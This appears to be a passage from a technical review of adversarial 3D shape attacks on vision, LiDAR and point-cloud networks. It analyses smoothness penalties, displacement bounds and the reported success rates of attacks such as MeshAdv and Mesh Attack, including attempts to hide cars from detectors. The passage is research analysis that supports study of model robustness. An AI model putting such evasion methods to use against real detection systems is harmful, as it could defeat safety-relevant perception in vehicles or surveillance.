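The loss therefore penalises isolated movements more than broad ones. The heaviest penalty falls on the roughening that small triangles make easy. If alternate rows of the grid move up and down by $d$, each vertex has four neighbours at a difference of $2d$, and the penalty is $16d^2$ per vertex. MeshAdv's results show the effect on the tail fin of an altered aeroplane, where adjacent vertices mostly moved in similar directions.

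Shifting the whole object adds nothing to this loss, and a wide bulge or a bent wing adds little as long as the displacement changes gradually. Xiao and colleagues also use the loss to report how large their deformations are, but a low value means only that neighbouring vertices moved alike, and they may still have moved far from where they started.

The penalty for moving a single vertex doesn't depend on the size of the triangles, so on a finer mesh an attacker can change the shading more for the same penalty.

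The Laplacian loss on positions looks similar but compares the vertices themselves:

$$L_{\text{lap}} = \sum_i \Big\| v'_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{q \in N(i)} v'_q \Big\|^2$$

Each term is the squared distance from a vertex to the average position of its neighbours. On the flat grid, moving one vertex a distance $d$ at right angles to the surface adds $\tfrac{7}{6}d^2$ to the loss, while moving it and its six neighbours together adds $\tfrac{7}{3}d^2$, so this loss favours group movements even more strongly.

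On a real object, the main difference is that this loss does not compare the deformed mesh with the original shape. The corner of a table or the edge of a wing already adds a lot to the loss before the attack begins, so the attacker can lower the total by rounding it off. Shrinking the object also lowers the loss, by about 2% for a 1% reduction in size. Mariani and colleagues require only the displacement to be smooth, because smoothing the whole surface would remove its detail.

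Tu and colleagues could accept this because one version of their roof object starts as a plain sphere and has no detail to preserve. TT3D starts from recognisable objects but also uses the positional loss, and relies on other terms to keep the objects close to the originals.

Both formulas for Laplacian smoothing give the same value after the entire object moves a metre to the left. They therefore don't measure how far a vertex has moved from its original position, although Hull and colleagues describe Laplacian smoothing in their survey as minimising that deviation.

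Both losses also allow a surface to pass through itself, because they depend only on vertices that share an edge. If a chair leg bends into the leg next to it, the collision adds nothing to either loss.

### Edge lengths and angles between faces

The edge-length loss discourages stretched triangles and stray vertices. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, define it as the average length of all $M$ edges:

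$$L_{\text{edge}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} l_k$$

Because a vertex that shoots out of the surface drags several long edges behind it, the loss discourages spikes. It has much less effect on small movements at right angles to the surface. Take an edge 0.035 long, roughly the size in a mesh with 10,000 vertices, and move one end by 0.002. (The numbers are again only for illustration.) At right angles to the edge, the new length is

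$$\sqrt{0.035^2 + 0.002^2} \approx 0.03506$$

The edge is only 0.16% longer. The same movement along the edge would lengthen it by 5.7%, 35 times as much.

The movement at right angles to the surface is the one that changes shading, because it tilts the surrounding triangles (here by about 3.8 degrees). A spike 0.1 high is 50 times taller than this displacement but adds over 1,200 times as much edge length. The edge-length loss therefore works reasonably well against stray vertices but barely penalizes the fine relief that an attack on shading produces. Huang and colleagues include it in TT3D to keep the surface smooth, though the Laplacian term seems better suited to that.

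Like the positional Laplacian loss, this formula gives a lower loss when the mesh shrinks. An attacker could avoid that by penalising changes from the original edge lengths instead. Mariani and colleagues use a similar method, comparing the distances between each vertex and the vertices up to three edges away before and after the attack.

Normal consistency measures bending directly. Zhu and colleagues average, over all pairs of neighbouring faces $i$ and $j$,

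$$L_{\text{norm}} = \text{mean}\,\big(1 - n_i \cdot n_j\big)$$

A pair of faces in the same plane adds nothing to the penalty. Raising one vertex of the flat grid by 0.002 bends the surface by 3.8 degrees along 12 edges, and each edge adds about 0.0022 to the sum before averaging. A right-angled edge adds 1, as much as some 460 of those small bends. The penalty therefore discourages the shading attack, but it also heavily penalizes the object's own sharp edges. It limits gradual bending less, since a curve spread over many faces adds less than a single crease through the same angle.

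*Topo-ADV* has a penalty with the same name that compares each altered normal with the original normal at that point, which protects sharp edges. In an attack on images, it would also penalize the surface tilts that change the shading, so the attacker would have to rely mostly on changing the outline.

Mesh Attack, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, introduced, has a term called edge length whose printed formula contains no lengths:

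$$L = \sum_i (\cos\theta_i + 1)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two faces that meet at edge $i$. The penalty is zero on a flat surface, where the angle is 180 degrees, and grows as the surface bends. Because of the square, a bend of 3.8 degrees adds only about 0.000005, while a right angle adds 1. If the program follows the formula, the term mostly prevents sharp folds and barely affects gentle bends.

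### Distance from the original shape

The terms so far control how smooth the surface or its movement is. A separate group of terms keeps the altered object near the original. The Chamfer distance takes points $S$ on the original and $S'$ on the altered shape and measures how far each is from the nearest point of the other set. Zhang and colleagues use squared distances:

$$L_{\text{ch}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \min_{y \in S'} \|x - y\|^2 + \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \|x - y\|^2$$

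Unlike the Laplacian losses, the nearest-point distance penalises an object that drifts away as a whole. It allows points to slide along the surface, because the nearest point needn't be the one they started from.

The Chamfer distance is also an average, so an isolated error adds little to it. Suppose a mesh has 10,000 vertices, spaced about 0.035 apart, and the distance is computed between vertices. If every vertex moves in or out by 0.002, the Chamfer distance is 0.000008. If a single vertex moves out by 0.1, a twentieth of the object's length, the Chamfer distance is only about 0.0000011. The spike would be obvious, but its Chamfer distance is about one-seventh that of the shallow relief, which a person might well miss.

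When Zhang and colleagues used the Chamfer distance as the only shape term, they got surfaces that intersected themselves and sometimes had stray vertices. They therefore combine three terms: the Chamfer distance (weight 1.0), the Laplacian loss on positions (0.5) and the term they call edge length (0.2).

TT3D has the same combination, with weights of 3,000 for the Chamfer distance, 0.001 for smoothness and 0.01 for the remaining term. These weights don't show the terms' relative importance, because the terms have different scales. One is an average of tiny squared distances, and another may be a sum over thousands of vertices. Huang and colleagues add a fourth term, the squared difference between images of the original and the altered object from various viewpoints. It limits changes in colour as well as shape.

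Zhu and colleagues try to hide cars from infrared detectors with stickers cut from aluminium film. The mesh serves only to generate the outline of a sticker, as if it cast a shadow. Since there is no original object to preserve, they measure the Chamfer distance to a sphere, which favours a compact outline that is easy to cut.

A displacement bound is stricter than any of these penalties. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, no vertex may move more than $\epsilon$ along any axis. After each gradient step, projection puts every coordinate that has gone too far back at the limit:

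$$\Delta v \leftarrow \max(-\epsilon,\, \min(\epsilon,\, \Delta v))$$

The usual limit of 2 centimetres on each axis lets a vertex move at most 3.46 centimetres, diagonally. On the traffic cone, the average displacement summed over the three axes was 5.92 centimetres out of a possible 6, so the limit determined how far the vertices moved more than the smoothness penalty did. The attack succeeds less often when the limit is tighter.

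A bound rules out long spikes and drift, but it applies to each vertex separately, so two neighbours can still move to opposite limits. If the triangles are small compared with $\epsilon$, a vertex can even cross the opposite edge and flip its triangle. A safe bound therefore depends on the mesh.

Mesh Attack instead limits the length of each displacement vector and scales down any that exceed 0.1. Its success rate was 85.4% with the cap at 0.1 and 5.5% with the cap at 0.02. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a very loose cap leaves stray vertices in most of the altered shapes, despite the three penalties.

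Tu and colleagues avoid projection because it can conflict with momentum, which many optimisers use to make each step partly continue the previous ones. If the program stops a vertex at the limit without correcting the momentum, the optimiser keeps pushing it past the limit. They instead write each coordinate as $\pm b\,\sigma(u)$, where $b$ is the maximum size, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $u$ can be any number. The optimiser can then change $u$ freely, and the coordinate's magnitude never exceeds $b$. This limits the size of the object, not its distance from the starting shape.

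The attacks that move mesh vertices combine these terms as follows:

| Attack | What the network reads | Shape penalties | Built-in or hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (MeshAdv) | images | Laplacian displacement | none |
| Huang and colleagues (TT3D) | images | Chamfer, Laplacian on positions, edge length, image difference | none |
| Zhu and colleagues | infrared images | normal consistency, edge length, Chamfer to a sphere, Laplacian on positions | control points |
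| *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* | images and LiDAR | Laplacian displacement, plus a term that keeps the object above the road | bound per axis |
| Tu and colleagues | LiDAR | Laplacian on positions | maximum size |
| Zhang and colleagues (Mesh Attack) | point clouds | Chamfer, Laplacian on positions, bending | maximum displacement |

None of these formulas measures whether a person would notice the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no accepted measure of perceived similarity for 3D shapes, so each research group has to choose a geometric substitute.

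### Tests that remove one penalty

Repeating an attack without a penalty can show what that penalty does. For attacks on images alone, no test seems to remove a single shape term. MeshAdv includes no such comparison, Huang and colleagues vary only the overall weight, and Zhu and colleagues remove their smoothing losses as a group.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* tests the effect of a Laplacian displacement loss on a cone altered to fool a camera network and a LiDAR network together. Adding the loss reduced the share of the cone's faces that cut through other faces from 88.73% to 14.43%. It also lowered the average curvature from 1.68 to 0.69, close to the 0.72 of an unaltered cone. The attack succeeded in every scene with or without the loss.

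The 2-centimetre bound applied in both cases, so a bound alone did not prevent a badly tangled surface. The Laplacian loss removed most of the tangling, but not all of it. Because the success rate was already 100%, the results can't show whether removing the smoothness penalty makes the attack easier. Raising the penalty to ten times its default weight did make the attack less effective, reducing the success rate to 65%.

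Zhang and colleagues tested each term of Mesh Attack separately against PointNet, a classifier that reads point clouds. The success rate was 85.4% with all three terms, 96.6% without the Chamfer distance, 85.8% without the edge length term, and 74.7% without the Laplacian loss. Removing a restriction should make an attack easier, so the drop without the Laplacian loss is odd. It happened possibly because PointNet reads points sampled at random from the surface, and a smooth deformation may be more likely than a jagged one to still fool the classifier when the points are resampled. If so, the benefit might not carry over to images, where the renderer draws the whole visible surface each time.

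The effect of mesh resolution is another reason not to transfer these numbers to images. Mesh Attack succeeded 96.3% of the time on meshes with 2,000 faces but only 46.7% with 32,000, whereas Liu and colleagues found finer meshes easier to attack through a renderer. A point-cloud classifier responds to the positions of points, while a rendered image also contains shading, which changes when a triangle tilts slightly.

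### Allowing only smooth deformations

A penalty discourages rough deformations, but an attacker can also rule them out by choosing variables that can't describe them. Mariani and colleagues do this with the eigenvectors of the mesh's Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a quantity varies between neighbouring vertices. These eigenvectors are wave patterns over the surface. The first is constant, the next few vary slowly from one end of the object to the other, and later ones have more and more ripples.

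They write the altered vertices as

$$V' = V + \Phi w$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the first $k$ eigenvectors and $w$ is a table of $k \times 3$ numbers, one for each wave and axis. The attacker optimises $w$ instead of the vertices. With their usual choice of $k = 40$, that is 120 numbers, compared with 30,000 coordinates for a mesh of 10,000 vertices. Fine jitter doesn't need a penalty because no combination of the 40 waves can produce it.

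For untargeted attacks, the program instead moves the vertices freely for one step, keeps only the first $k$ waves of the displacement, caps its size, and repeats.

Mariani and colleagues compared their restricted targeted attack with an unrestricted version, using scans of people in different poses. The restricted attack succeeded in all cases and the unrestricted one in 63.8%. The restricted attack moved the vertices about 44% farther on average but changed the curvature of the surface only one-seventh as much. Limiting how far vertices move therefore evidently does not control how rough the result looks.

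The choice of $k$ is a compromise between a successful attack and a natural shape. One of their example attacks failed with $k = 10$ and succeeded with $k = 100$, but the larger value distorted the person's head and elongated the fingers. Some of their smooth deformations also looked unnatural, and they say the method in its current form isn't suitable for rigid objects, which people don't expect to bend.

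They attacked networks that read meshes or point clouds, not images. A rough calculation suggests that the same restriction would hinder an attacker more if the attack relied on shading. On a sphere of radius 1, the first 40 eigenvectors contain no waves much shorter than 1 unit. A wave of that length and a height of 0.002 tilts the surface by at most 0.7 degrees, compared with 3.8 degrees when a single vertex moves by 0.002. To reach 3.8 degrees, the wave would have to be about 0.011 high, which on a 40-metre aeroplane is 21 centimetres instead of 4. However, a long wave changes the shading over a large area, and people may find it harder to notice.

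Later attacks restrict the deformation in other ways. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025), which also concerns point clouds, puts a structured cage around the object and deforms the object through it. The paper argues that strict limits on individual points often make an attack less transferable and easier to defend against.

Zhu and colleagues apply the idea in an attack on images. When they optimised the vertices directly, the mesh developed many peaks, which would have made the stickers hard to cut out. They instead move a set of control points, and each vertex follows a weighted average of the points' movements. The control points and the smoothing losses each made the shapes smoother and the stickers quicker to produce, and using both worked best. But the detector only receives images of a car with flat stickers on it, not of the mesh,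 so the experiment doesn't show how much shading an attacker gives up by restricting the deformation this way.

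## Tests in the renderer used to make the shape

Both 2018 papers first test their shapes with the same network, renderer, camera position and lighting used to make them, which are the conditions that favour the attacker most. Xiao and colleagues measured how often MeshAdv can force a classifier to output a chosen label, and Liu and colleagues compared deliberate displacements with random ones. The networks they attacked (DenseNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-101 and the detector YOLOv3) were standard at the time. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the success rates describe image recognition in 2018.

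### How MeshAdv was tested on classifiers

Xiao and colleagues took their uniformly coloured objects from PASCAL3D+, a benchmark that includes 3D models of everyday objects. They used seven classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. For each class they kept 72 combinations of camera position and lighting, for a total of 504 images.

Camera positions were random, on any side of the object and at any height from level with it to directly overhead. One lamp and ambient light lit the object. The lamp's direction was also random, but always within 60 degrees of the viewing direction. This limit suits an attack on shading, because a lamp on the camera's side of the object lights most of the faces the camera can see, and faces that no lamp reaches have no shading gradient.

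Both classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so Xiao and colleagues matched the seven classes to ImageNet labels. They then discarded every image that either network misclassified, so both networks started with 100% accuracy on the remaining images.

The filter may have removed a lot of images. In *Strike With a Pose*, Alcorn (2019) rendered 3D objects from 30 ImageNet classes in arbitrary positions and orientations, and found that ImageNet classifiers gave the correct label for only 3.09% of the possible poses. Xiao and colleagues used a narrower range of views, so they probably discarded a smaller share, but they don't report the number. Their results apply to views in which the networks were right before the attack, and in many other views the networks would have been wrong without any attack.

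Xiao and colleagues attacked each of the 504 images six times, once towards each of the other classes, making 3,024 targeted attacks on each network. At 5,000 optimisation steps per attack, that is about 15 million renderings per network.

### Success rates and the size of the changes

Some targets are easier to reach than others, so the results come in three versions. The best case counts only the easiest of the six target classes, the worst case counts only the hardest, and the average case counts all six. For attacks on shape, Xiao and colleagues report:

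| Network | Case | Success rate | Laplacian displacement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | best | 100.0% | 0.000084 |
| DenseNet | average | 100.0% | 0.00018 |
| DenseNet | worst | 100.0% | 0.00030 |
| Inception-v3 | best | 100.0% | 0.000048 |
| Inception-v3 | average | 99.8% | 0.00012 |
| Inception-v3 | worst | 98.6% | 0.00023 |

The Inception-v3 figures are consistent with seven failures among the 3,024 attacks, each on a different image. Seven failures would be 0.2% of all attacks, or 1.4% counting only the hardest target for each image.

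An attacker who would accept any of the six wrong labels gets the best-case result. A true untargeted attack should be easier still, because any wrong ImageNet label would count.

Since MeshAdv's binary search weakens the shape penalty whenever an attack fails, the more informative question is how much the shapes had to change.

The original table calls the last column "average distance", but its values come from the Laplacian displacement loss and aren't lengths. We can still get a rough idea of the deformation from them. Suppose that a nearly flat surface consists of equilateral triangles and that the vertices move only along the normal. If a triangle with side $a$ tilts by a small angle $\theta$ (in radians), the squared differences between its corners' displacements add up to $\tfrac{3}{2}a^2\theta^2$. The area of the triangle is $A = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{4}a^2$. Each edge belongs to two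 triangles and the loss counts it twice, so the total is

$$L_{\text{shape}} = 2\sqrt{3}\, \sum_i A_i\, \theta_i^2$$

Under these assumptions, the loss measures how much the faces tilt, weighted by their area. If an object has a surface area of 4 square units, which is plausible for something that fits between −1 and 1 on each axis, DenseNet's average loss of 0.00018 corresponds to a typical tilt of 0.2 degrees. That tilt changes the brightness of a white face at 45 degrees to a full-strength lamp by less than one level out of 255. If only a tenth of the surface tilts, the angle there is about 0.65 degrees and the brightness changes by about 2 levels.

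Xiao and colleagues also ran the experiment as a texture attack, fixing the shape and letting the colour of each face change, with success rates between 98.6% and 100%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical colour change in the average case was 0.011 for DenseNet and 0.013 for Inception-v3, or about 3 levels out of 255. A brightness change of about 2 levels from shape is therefore at least plausible. A change in the object's outline could add to the effect, since a broad bulge adds little to this loss.

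This assumes that the table reports the sum in Xiao and colleagues' formula. If they averaged it over the vertices instead, the tilts would be larger by a factor of the square root of the number of vertices. With 10,000 vertices, they would be 100 times larger, typically around 20 degrees. Such a surface would look crumpled, but Xiao and colleagues describe the changes as barely noticeable and illustrate them with randomly selected examples. The table therefore more likely reports the sum, but it would have been better to report how far the vertices moved.

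The ratios don't depend on this question. Because the loss is a sum of squares, a deformation with twice the displacement everywhere has four times the loss. By this measure, the hardest target took 1.9 times as much deformation as the easiest for DenseNet and 2.2 times as much for Inception-v3.

### Which parts of the object move

Xiao and colleagues also coloured the altered meshes by how far each vertex had moved, and found the largest movements in sharply curved regions close to the camera, such as edges. They attribute this to shading, because moving a vertex there changes the normals a lot, which changes the light on the faces and hence the pixels.

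This explanation is probably right about shading but incomplete about curvature. The same movement tilts a shorter triangle more, but after the resampling in MeshLab, triangle heights should be similar on a flat wing and at a sharp edge, so something else must make the curved regions more useful.

The gradient formula suggests two reasons. At an edge, the faces around a vertex have different normals, so the shading gradient can move the vertex in more directions than it can on a flat part. A curved region also has faces at many angles to the lamp, including slanted ones, whose shading changes most with a small tilt.

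Edges are also often part of the outline, where the Neural Mesh Renderer uses its own approximate gradient. The heatmaps don't distinguish the effect of this gradient from that of shading.

Vertices closer to the camera tend to get larger gradients because a face at half the distance covers about four times as many pixels, and the gradient at its corners adds up the contributions of all of them. Faces on the far side cover no pixels, so their vertices move mainly because the Laplacian loss pulls them along with their neighbours.

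The evidence for the link with curvature is visual. Xiao and colleagues place a displacement map next to a curvature map for one object, but they don't calculate a correlation across the 504 images.

### Random displacements as a baseline

If a network's answer is fragile, almost any damage to the object could change it. Testing whether the attack does more than that requires comparing it with random displacements of the same size. MeshAdv does not make this comparison, but *Adversarial Geometry and Lighting using a Differentiable Renderer* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018), an early version of *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, does.

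They collected 75 detailed, textured models from two online marketplaces and rendered them with different backgrounds, viewing directions and fields of view. They kept only images that ResNet-101, also trained on ImageNet, classified correctly, and evaluated the attacks on 10,000 examples. With no limit on the deformation, they could always fool the network. They deliberately left these attacks unlimited, arguing that real changes in shape and light are often large and easy to see.

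In one of their single-view examples, ResNet-101 labelled a turtle as a loggerhead turtle with 67% confidence before the attack and as an assault rifle with 87% confidence afterwards (also reported in the Liu and colleagues poster). In another, its confidence went from 99% in "banana" to 91% in "slug", with 1% left for "banana". Unlike the plain models in MeshAdv, these objects kept a realistic texture, so the network was wrong even though the colours still fitted the correct label.

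Liu and colleagues compared adversarial displacements with random ones, and in both they let no vertex move more than 0.002 units along any axis. The random displacements fooled ResNet-101 in 17.5% of cases. The adversarial ones succeeded more often, which is evidence that the direction of the movement matters and not only its size.

Still, 17.5% is high for random changes. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that random pixel changes five times as large as a known successful attack typically fooled a network on fewer than 5% of images. The comparison is loose because the networks and images were different, but it raises the question of why random shapes work so well.

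One likely reason is that a limit of 0.002 isn't very strict on a fine mesh. If each coordinate changes by a random amount between −0.002 and 0.002, and the triangles are 0.03 high, a typical triangle tilts by about 3.8 degrees. On a white surface at 45 degrees to a full-strength lamp, a typical face then gets brighter or darker by 8 or 9 levels, which makes the whole object look grainy. The filter also only required the correct label to come first, so if that label had barely beaten the second, a little grain could be enough to reverse the order.

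An untargeted success rate under this limit should therefore be compared with 17.5% rather than zero. The missing baseline matters less for MeshAdv, because random displacements may often produce some wrong label but would rarely produce the one the attacker chose.

Xiao and colleagues object that the changes made by Liu and colleagues, for instance in lighting, are visible, and that the wrong labels seem close to the correct ones, such as jaguar and elephant. The objection about labels doesn't apply to the turtle, which looks nothing like a rifle, but it does to the banana and the slug. Using a fixed set of targets, as in MeshAdv, prevents an attacker from picking convenient ones.

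They also point out that Liu and colleagues wrote their own renderer, so it is hard to tell whether the weakness comes from how the network handles the object or from a peculiarity of the renderer. The objection is good, but it applies to every test that uses only one renderer. The Neural Mesh Renderer is open source and better known, but it simplifies light in much the same way.

### Hiding other objects from a detector

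Xiao and colleagues also attacked YOLOv3, which was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Here they altered one object to hide another.

The first scene is a synthetic room with a desk and a chair, lit by one lamp and weak ambient light. On the desk is the Stanford Bunny, a rabbit model often used for tests in graphics research. The rabbit was optimised to make YOLOv3 miss either the table or everything in the picture. Changing either the rabbit's shape or its texture was enough for each goal.

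In the second scene, they rendered a mesh into a real outdoor photograph of a dog and a bicycle. They estimated the light of the sky from the photograph and lit the mesh to match. One altered shape made the detector miss the dog, and another made it miss the bicycle. They also made control images with the unaltered mesh, to rule out that simply adding an object had hidden the dog or the bicycle.

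A rabbit can keep a detector like YOLOv3 from finding a table because the detector calculates the score of each box from a large area of the image, including whatever stands on or near the object. The gradient of the table's score therefore extends to the pixels that show the rabbit, and from there to the rabbit's vertices. The sticker that Brown and colleagues placed beside a banana relied on a similar effect in a classifier, although the sticker was far more conspicuous.

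This could be more useful to an attacker than disguising the altered object itself, because it wouldn't require access to the object being hidden. But there is much less evidence for it than for attacks on classifiers. Xiao and colleagues show four altered images of the room, two of them with a changed shape, and two of the outdoor scene. They selected and arranged these scenes themselves and give no success rate, so we can't tell how often the attack fails or how close the altered object has to be. The outdoor scene is also only partly real, because its background is a photograph but the altered object is still an image from the attacker's own renderer.

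### What people recognised

MeshAdv is meant to leave the object recognisable to people. To test this, Xiao and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw an altered object for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose between the correct label and the attacker's target, which appeared in random order. Five people judged each image. The 49 participants gave 3,820 answers, of which 99.29% were correct.

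That leaves only about 27 wrong answers, so people could still recognise the altered objects. Xiao and colleagues allowed each participant at most 50 trials, so 49 people could have given no more than 2,450 answers, which is fewer than the paper reports. Either one of the numbers is wrong or a trial could include more than one image. The discrepancy seems unlikely to affect the result much, given how few answers were wrong.

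A bigger problem is that they describe the study as evidence that the changes are negligible to human perception, although participants never had to look for a change. They only had to decide, for example, whether an object was an aeroplane or a bicycle. Participants could easily recognise an aeroplane with dented wings and a rough fuselage, and guessing alone would give 50% correct answers. To support their conclusion, the study would have had to show participants the original and altered objects side by side and ask which one had been altered. If participants did no better than chance, the change would be unnoticeable under those conditions.

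The study also doesn't include unaltered objects, so it doesn't give the normal error rate for such brief views. It reports one figure for all the altered meshes, without separating shape from texture, so it can't show whether a deformation is harder to notice than paint.

### One shape for each image

These experiments are convincing evidence that adversarial shapes exist. Xiao and colleagues found a deformation that produced the chosen label for nearly every combination of image and target they tried. A much lower success rate would have been enough, since a single clear example refutes the idea that a network that recognises an object will also recognise slightly deformed versions of it.

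The rates are harder to interpret for an attacker who wants to build a physical object, because the 3,024 attacks on each network produced a separate mesh for every image and target. The aeroplane mesh that DenseNet classifies as a bicycle from one side is different from the one it classifies as a bicycle from above. A manufactured aeroplane has only one shape, and the camera will see it from more than one position.

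The optimiser also adjusts thousands of vertex coordinates to fit a single image, and the test then uses that same image. The shape may depend on coincidences that disappear when the camera moves slightly, such as how a particular row of triangles lines up with the pixels or reflects the lamp's light. The loss does not penalise this because it is computed from only one view and one lighting setup.

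Xiao and colleagues claim that they can fool these networks under any fixed rendering conditions. That is somewhat too broad, since they tested only seven classes, with a lamp near the camera and in views that both networks had classified correctly. Their further tests suggest that success depends heavily on keeping the conditions fixed, because success rates fell when they moved the camera to new angles and targeted attacks rarely worked in a different renderer.

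## Tests from camera angles not used to make the shape

To make a shape that works from more than one camera position, an attacker can optimise it against several images at once, each from a different angle. Xiao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested whether their shapes also worked from angles not used in the optimisation, and got very different results.

### One shape, several images

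The attacker renders the mesh from $k$ cameras, runs the network on each image, and adds up the gradients:

$$V \leftarrow V - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial C_i}{\partial V}$$

Here $C_i$ is the loss for the image from camera $i$, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Liu and colleagues give this sum for their lighting attacks, and the shape version has the same form. Expectation over transformation is similar but draws new random views at every step, whereas this method uses a fixed set of views.

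Every camera that sees one of a vertex's faces contributes to the vertex's movement. If the contributions point the same way, the vertex moves much as it would in an attack on one view, but opposite contributions cancel. A matt face under a fixed lamp has the same brightness from every direction, so the attacker can't brighten it for one camera and darken it for another.

This also helps the attacker, because the shading a deformation creates stays fixed to the surface, like paint, as long as the lamp doesn't move. But the image still changes in several ways when the camera moves.

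Moving the camera brings other faces of the mesh into view. When a distant camera moves around a sphere through an angle $\alpha$, previously hidden surface makes up $(1 - \cos\alpha)/2$ of the sphere's area in the new image. This share is 1.7% at 15 degrees, 25% at 60 degrees and 100% from the opposite side. The visible surface changes faster for objects with wings or legs, because their parts hide one another.

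The outline changes sooner as the camera moves. A sphere's outlines from two different directions share only two points, so a dent that alters the outline from one camera angle is only a dent in the surface from another.

A small turn shifts the pattern across the pixels. If a sphere of radius 1 is 200 pixels wide in the image, turning it by 2 degrees moves the point nearest the camera by about 3.5 pixels. A triangle 0.03 units high covers about 3 pixels at that point, so each face ends up roughly where its neighbour was. A shape that depends on how particular faces line up with the pixels could therefore fail after a turn that a person would barely notice.

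### MeshAdv on 20 unseen views

Xiao and colleagues optimised shapes on images from 5, 10 or 15 azimuth angles, meaning positions of the camera around the object. They then tested each shape on another 20 views from the same range of angles. The attacks were targeted, and these are the success rates on the unseen views:

| Training views | 45 to 60 degrees | 35 to 70 degrees | 15 to 75 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
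| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Attacks on a single fixed view succeeded close to 100% of the time. In these tests, the widest range of camera angles covers only a sixth of a full circle, and even the best shapes for that range succeed less than half the time.

More training views help in every column. In the widest range, every five additional views add ten percentage points, with no sign of levelling off at 15 views. Results for 50 or 100 views would have been useful.

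A wider range lowers the success rate partly because the training views are farther apart. Five views in the narrowest range are on average 3 degrees apart, ten views in the middle range 3.5 degrees, and 15 views in the widest range 4 degrees. The success rates for these combinations are 67%, 58% and 48%. Such a steep fall for such a small increase in spacing suggests that the range itself also matters, as one would expect if a single set of vertices has to work in more varied images.

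The 79% success rate is surprisingly low given that, with 15 evenly spaced training views across 15 degrees, no test view is much more than half a degree from a training view. The shapes may depend on details that change within half a degree. Or the optimiser may have failed on some of the training views too, in which case the shapes carried over to new views quite well. Xiao and colleagues don't report the success rate on the training views, so one can't tell which explanation is right.

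They also don't report how far the shapes had to change. Athalye and colleagues found that textures generally need larger alterations to stay adversarial across a wider range of transformations, and the same is probably true of shapes. The shapes trained on 15 views might therefore look worse than those trained on one.

The description of this test also omits the network, the objects and the number of meshes. Each setting must have had more than one result, because a single mesh tested on 20 views can only give multiples of 5%. Nor does the description include whether the lamp stayed in place or moved with the camera. If the lamp moved, the shading changed with every view, which would make the attacker's task harder.

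### Five views out of 500

Liu and colleagues sampled 500 views of a shape in which the network was right before the attack. They optimised either the shape or the lighting on one or five of these views, then measured how often the result fooled the network:

| Training views | Shape | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 64.2% |

According to the caption, these rates are for unseen views, but according to the text, the evaluation covered all the views. The rates fit the text better, because all four correspond to whole numbers of views out of 500 (3, 18, 147 and 321), while no whole number out of 499 unseen views rounds to 29.4%. If the rates do come from one shape and include successful training views, the rates for unseen views are lower. Leaving out the training views would reduce the rate for shape from 0.6% to about 0.4% with one training view, and from 3.6% to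 about 2.6% with five.

A single shape would also be very thin evidence, since some objects may be much easier to attack from many sides than others.

The comparison with lighting is still informative because both attacks were tested the same way. A lighting change affects every side of the object, but a shape change made for one camera does not, because vertices on the far side get no gradient and the update rule of Liu and colleagues has no smoothness penalty to move them with the visible ones. From behind, the object therefore looks almost the same as it did before the attack, when the network was right about that view.

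But this can't be the whole explanation, because many of the 500 views presumably overlapped with the training view, and the altered shape failed in nearly all of those too.

### Why the two tests disagree

With five training views, MeshAdv succeeded on 28% to 67% of unseen views, compared with 3.6% for Liu and colleagues. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Xiao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
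|---|---|---|
| Objects | uniformly coloured | realistic textures |
| Range of views | 15, 35 or 60 degrees | not given |
| Limit on displacement | smoothness penalty only | not given for this test |
| Optimisation steps | five rounds of 1,000 | usually fewer than 10 |
| Gradient at outlines | approximated | ignored |
| Goal | targeted | not given |

The range of views is the most likely reason for the gap. In another part of their work, Liu and colleagues used 16 viewing directions spread all around each object. If the 500 views were spread the same way, five training views would be 72 degrees apart on average. MeshAdv's success rate had already fallen to 28% at a spacing of 12 degrees, so 3.6% at 72 degrees would not be surprising. MeshAdv's table confirms that the range matters. Liu and colleagues don't give the range of their 500 views, so it is unclear whether it explains the whole gap.

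A tight displacement bound could also explain a low rate, because it leaves less room to find a shape that works from several views. Liu and colleagues used a bound of 0.002 units per axis when they compared their shapes with random ones, but they don't say whether it applied here.

Another experiment provides some evidence that size matters. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tried to hide cars from three detectors that use overhead images. They optimised one pattern of displacements for many different cars, which appeared at random rotations under a camera never more than 20 degrees from vertical. With the original colours, the altered shapes hid 89.8% of the cars that the detectors had found before, after subtracting cars that became detectable only because of the change.

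That is far above either of the 2018 results, but the surface could move by up to 40% of the car's width, or about 70 centimetres on a car 1.8 metres wide. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested a range of deformation sizes and concluded that only large ones work well without an adversarial texture. They consider a car deformed that much impractical to build or drive.

The views were also more alike than one might expect from random rotations. Turning a car under an overhead camera mostly rotates the image, and the roof and bonnet stay visible. By the sphere formula, moving the camera 20 degrees from vertical brings only 3% of new surface into the image. The experiment therefore combines large deformations with a favourable range of views. It also has a different goal, a disappearance attack.

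Taking more optimisation steps could either help or hurt the attack from new angles. A shape optimised for only ten steps may barely fool the network, so a small turn of the camera could undo the effect. Thousands of steps produce more confident errors but also give the optimiser more opportunity to exploit details of the training images. Neither group varied the number of steps and tested the results on unseen views. The lighting attack took similarly few steps and still reached 64.2%, so a short optimisation doesn't in itself prevent success from new angles.

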